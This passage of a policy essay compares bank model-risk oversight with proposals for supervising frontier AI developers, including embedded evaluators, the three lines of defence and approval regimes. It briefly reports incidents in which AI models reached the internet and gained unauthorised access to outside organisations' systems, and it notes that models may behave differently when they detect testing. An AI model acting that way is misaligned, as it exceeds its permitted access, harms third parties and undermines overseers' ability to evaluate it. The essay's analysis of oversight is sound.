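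This problem is smaller in a bank, because examiners have a right to the bank's documents, so an employee who hands them over is not making a personal decision to share secrets. US law also protects bank employees who report possible violations to a federal supervisor. SB 53 protects certain employees of frontier developers who report serious dangers to the state attorney general, federal authorities or responsible people inside the company, but it does not cover reports to a private evaluator such as METR.

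Under the 2011 guidance, challengers need incentives, competence and influence. AI safety researchers have the competence, but they often lack the formal authority and job security to keep objecting after a senior manager has said no. According to Basu, the New York Times reported in September that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began to hack outside systems. More warnings would not have helped much if the people giving them could not make anyone respond.

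Written rules on what staff may tell evaluators would remove some of the uncertainty. A developer could also promise not to dismiss a safety researcher over contact with an evaluator until someone outside the chain of command has reviewed the case. Rosenbacke and colleagues would go further and let a supervisor see who had objected to a decision, while the public saw only that someone had. A junior employee could then object without being publicly identified.

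### Where frontier AI differs from banking

Suppose a developer gave its challengers all the standing that a bank's validators have. Several differences would still make the job harder.

The most basic difference between banking and frontier AI is who bears the losses from a mistake. A bank with a bad lending model loses its own money, which gives its managers a reason to want good validation. A hypothetical AI developer worth $500 billion might earn $1 billion by releasing a model early, at a 1-in-1,000 risk of causing $10 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the company cannot lose more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is at most $0.5 billion, and a purely selfish owner would release the model. Bank capital models create a similar conflict because depositors and taxpayers may bear the losses, and European law requires prior approval for these models. The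 closest banking counterpart to frontier AI, if there is one, is probably the capital model rather than the credit card model.

Outcome data are also missing for the worst risks. A bank can compare predicted defaults with thousands of actual ones. Suppose each developer has a yearly probability $p$ of causing a disaster. To rule out a probability that high with 95% confidence, one would need $n$ disaster-free company-years, where

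$$(1-p)^n\le 0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad n\approx\frac{3}{p}$$

For a probability of 1 in 1,000, that comes to about 3,000 company-years, which six companies would need 500 years to accumulate, even if the technology did not change.

Near misses are more common, so evaluators can count them. After OpenAI disclosed its incident, Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 transcripts of its own evaluations. It eventually found four incidents in which its models had reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems, or about one in 35,000 transcripts. A developer could track that rate over time, much as a bank tracks overrides. But a falling rate would not prove that the danger was falling. Amodei worries that a more capable group of agents, no worse behaved than those in the OpenAI incident, could do catastrophic damage.

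A single developer's model also serves a huge number of users. Suppose 100 hospitals each build their own model, and each model has a 1% chance of a serious hidden flaw. On average, one hospital has a problem. If all 100 rent the same model, the average is still one, but it now comes from a 1% chance that every hospital has the problem at once. But one thorough evaluation of the shared model helps all 100 hospitals, whereas 100 separate models would need 100 evaluations. This is a strong argument for checking frontier models at the developer. According to the British surveys, banks that buy AI from vendors mostly lack the access to check it themselves.

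Very few outsiders can do that work yet. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), which announced a partnership with the consulting firm, acknowledged that there were no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity. Banks had a much easier start, because statisticians had been checking regressions for decades before 2011. The task is also harder for frontier AI, because a model that detects signs of testing may behave differently than it does in real use.

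Fast development makes the shortage worse. Suppose a developer finishes a new model every eight weeks, and one team needs twelve weeks to review it. After 48 weeks there are six models and four completed reviews. A second team would clear the backlog, but each review would still finish four weeks after the next model was ready. Only faster reviews or slower development could close that gap. Rosenbacke and colleagues call the accumulation of unresolved findings "review debt".

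### Three lines of defence

Some proposals borrow from banking despite these differences. The most modest concerns how a company organizes its own staff. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) takes a model that most banks already use and applies it to AI developers. In the first line, the managers who build and sell AI are responsible for its risks. The second line consists of specialists in risk, law and compliance, who support those managers and question their decisions. The third line is an internal audit team that is independent of management and reports directly to the board.

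The board needs that third line because it otherwise learns about risks mainly from the executives it is supposed to oversee. Schuett argued that outside auditors could not replace internal ones because they lack context, may not get sensitive information, and see the company only at intervals. Embedded evaluators avoid part of this problem because they stay on site. Schuett also advised developers not to assume that their existing safety and ethics teams did second-line work, because those teams rarely saw risk management as their responsibility.

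When Schuett wrote, neither large technology companies nor AI research labs appeared to have adopted the model. The accord now calls for something close to it, with an outside auditor added. Schuett thought adopting the model would probably uncover some gaps, such as a risk that two teams each believe the other is handling. Schuett also thought one of the best arguments for the model was that internal auditors could find safety practices that were not working and report them to the board.

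There is little evidence that the three lines model reduces risk. In a 2021 survey of 415 heads of internal audit in Austria, Germany and Switzerland, 96% of those at financial institutions said they had implemented the model. Yet Schuett found no high-quality study of whether it works. The closest evidence was on internal audit alone. In one survey of 37 audit heads at German multinationals, managers of audited units perceived a larger fall in risk than managers of other units, but actual risk may not have fallen. Banks' adoption of the model is evidence to AI developers that it is workable, but doesn't show that it will prevent a disaster.

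Critics of the three lines of defence model also say that it can create a false sense of security, because each line relies on the others. The second line may see only what the first chooses to show it, or lack the skill to question it. This lack of skill is probably a bigger problem in AI, where the people best able to question a research team are often its own members.

### From evaluators to supervisors

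More ambitious proposals would put authority outside the company. Wills's *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* proposes supervision by a government regulator. Rosenbacke and colleagues would begin with a contract under which participating developers pay into a common fund, which an independent body uses to employ a team inside each developer. The team could halt any action on a short, published list: starting a training run above a certain size, releasing a model above a certain capability, or letting agents operate outside a closed test environment.

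American bank supervision also began by agreement. Before the Federal Reserve was created, New York's clearing house inspected members when rumours spread about them, published its findings, and could suspend or expel a bank that failed the inspection. Expulsion hurt a bank because it needed the clearing house to settle payments with other banks. The accord has no comparable penalty, so a contract would have to create one. Customers or insurers could supply some of the pressure by refusing to deal with a developer that had dismissed its supervisor.

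A government could instead require approval before release. *Certified Safe* (2024) argues that this suits frontier AI because developers follow similar steps, so a regulator could add checkpoints without disrupting their work. Requiring approval would also give developers a reason to share safety information, and a regulator could recall a model that turned out to be dangerous. In June, Amodei compared frontier models with aircraft and called for binding rules like those of the Federal Aviation Administration.

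European banks' experience with prior approval suggests that model updates would cause the most trouble. A developer may change a model many times after release, and somebody has to decide which changes need a new review. In aviation, as Rosenbacke and colleagues recount, the regulator had let Boeing check its own aircraft before two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people. An AI approval agency that lacks its own experts may also end up relying on developers to check their own models.

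*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposes a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on how fast AI may improve itself, and a slower pace at the frontier. Bank governance has counterparts to the first three. Model risk rules never limited how fast a bank's models could improve, so the banking record offers no evidence about the last two.

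### Paperwork, capture and size

The most common objection is that developers would produce documents instead of improving safety. Critics can cite many examples from banking, such as the effort banks spent documenting absurd spellings in sanctions filters. A developer could also hold every meeting the accord calls for without changing anything.

Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest judging a developer by what its checks have changed. The developer would publish how many decisions it recorded, how many drew a challenge, and how many it changed as a result, along with whether it had ever used or tested its power to stop. If it reported 40 major decisions, 12 challenges and five changes, outsiders would have some evidence that objections mattered. If it reported no changes, either its plans were excellent or it ignored objections, and an auditor could investigate which. Managers could inflate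 these counts with trivial objections, so someone independent would have to read a sample.

Capture is harder to deal with. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) asks whether the AI industry should police itself at all. Karpf notes that Anthropic was leading the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public when its chief executive called for a slower pace. A leader may gain from rules that keep every company in its current position. That motive is a good reason not to let Anthropic write the details, though it doesn't make the proposal wrong. Accenture's role raises a similar concern because the firm makes money by helping businesses deploy AI.

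Paying evaluators from a common fund would make them less dependent on any one developer. A developer that pays its own evaluator can threaten all of that evaluator's income, but if six developers contribute equally to a fund, each can threaten only a sixth. The industry as a whole could still press for gentle treatment. Bank supervisors are familiar with this problem, since the OCC gets most of its funding from fees on the banks it supervises. But those fees are compulsory, so a bank cannot stop paying when it dislikes an examiner's findings.

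Rules may also favour large firms because much of the cost of compliance is fixed, as it was for small banks. Anthropic's share of the evaluation programme comes to about $200 million a year. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate that in eleven months the company had signed agreements for computing power worth up to $517 billion. Evaluation at that scale is a negligible expense for Anthropic, but it could exceed a new competitor's entire budget.

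US bank regulators dealt with this by exempting smaller banks. That works because a small bank usually has a small loan book, so its mistakes do limited damage. But a small AI developer could build a dangerous model, particularly as computing gets cheaper. An exemption based on what a model can do would therefore be safer than one based on the developer's revenue or staff. Even then, supervisors can do little once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, because anyone can run the model and no single company controls it.

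### Keeping the records that banks did not

Banking's most practical lesson for frontier AI oversight may be the need for better measurement. After fifteen years of model risk guidance, there is still no public record of when each model was ready, when validators approved it, and when the bank first used it. People debating whether the guidance slowed adoption therefore still rely on surveys and trade groups' letters.

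Frontier developers could avoid this with little effort. Rosenbacke and colleagues want them to publish how long each new generation of models took to build and how long independent reviewers with full access needed to complete a review whose scope was fixed beforehand. Adding the release date would show how much of the delay between finishing a model and releasing it could be due to the review. If a developer finished a model on 1 March, received the completed review on 20 March and released the model on 10 April, the review could account for at most 19 of the 40 days.

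Six companies are too few for a statistical comparison with developers that did not sign the accord, and the signatories differ from the rest in many ways. But with dates for individual models, researchers could measure delay directly, which nobody can do for banks. The developers would have to start recording those dates soon, while they can still measure how long releases take without the auditors, who start work in 2027.
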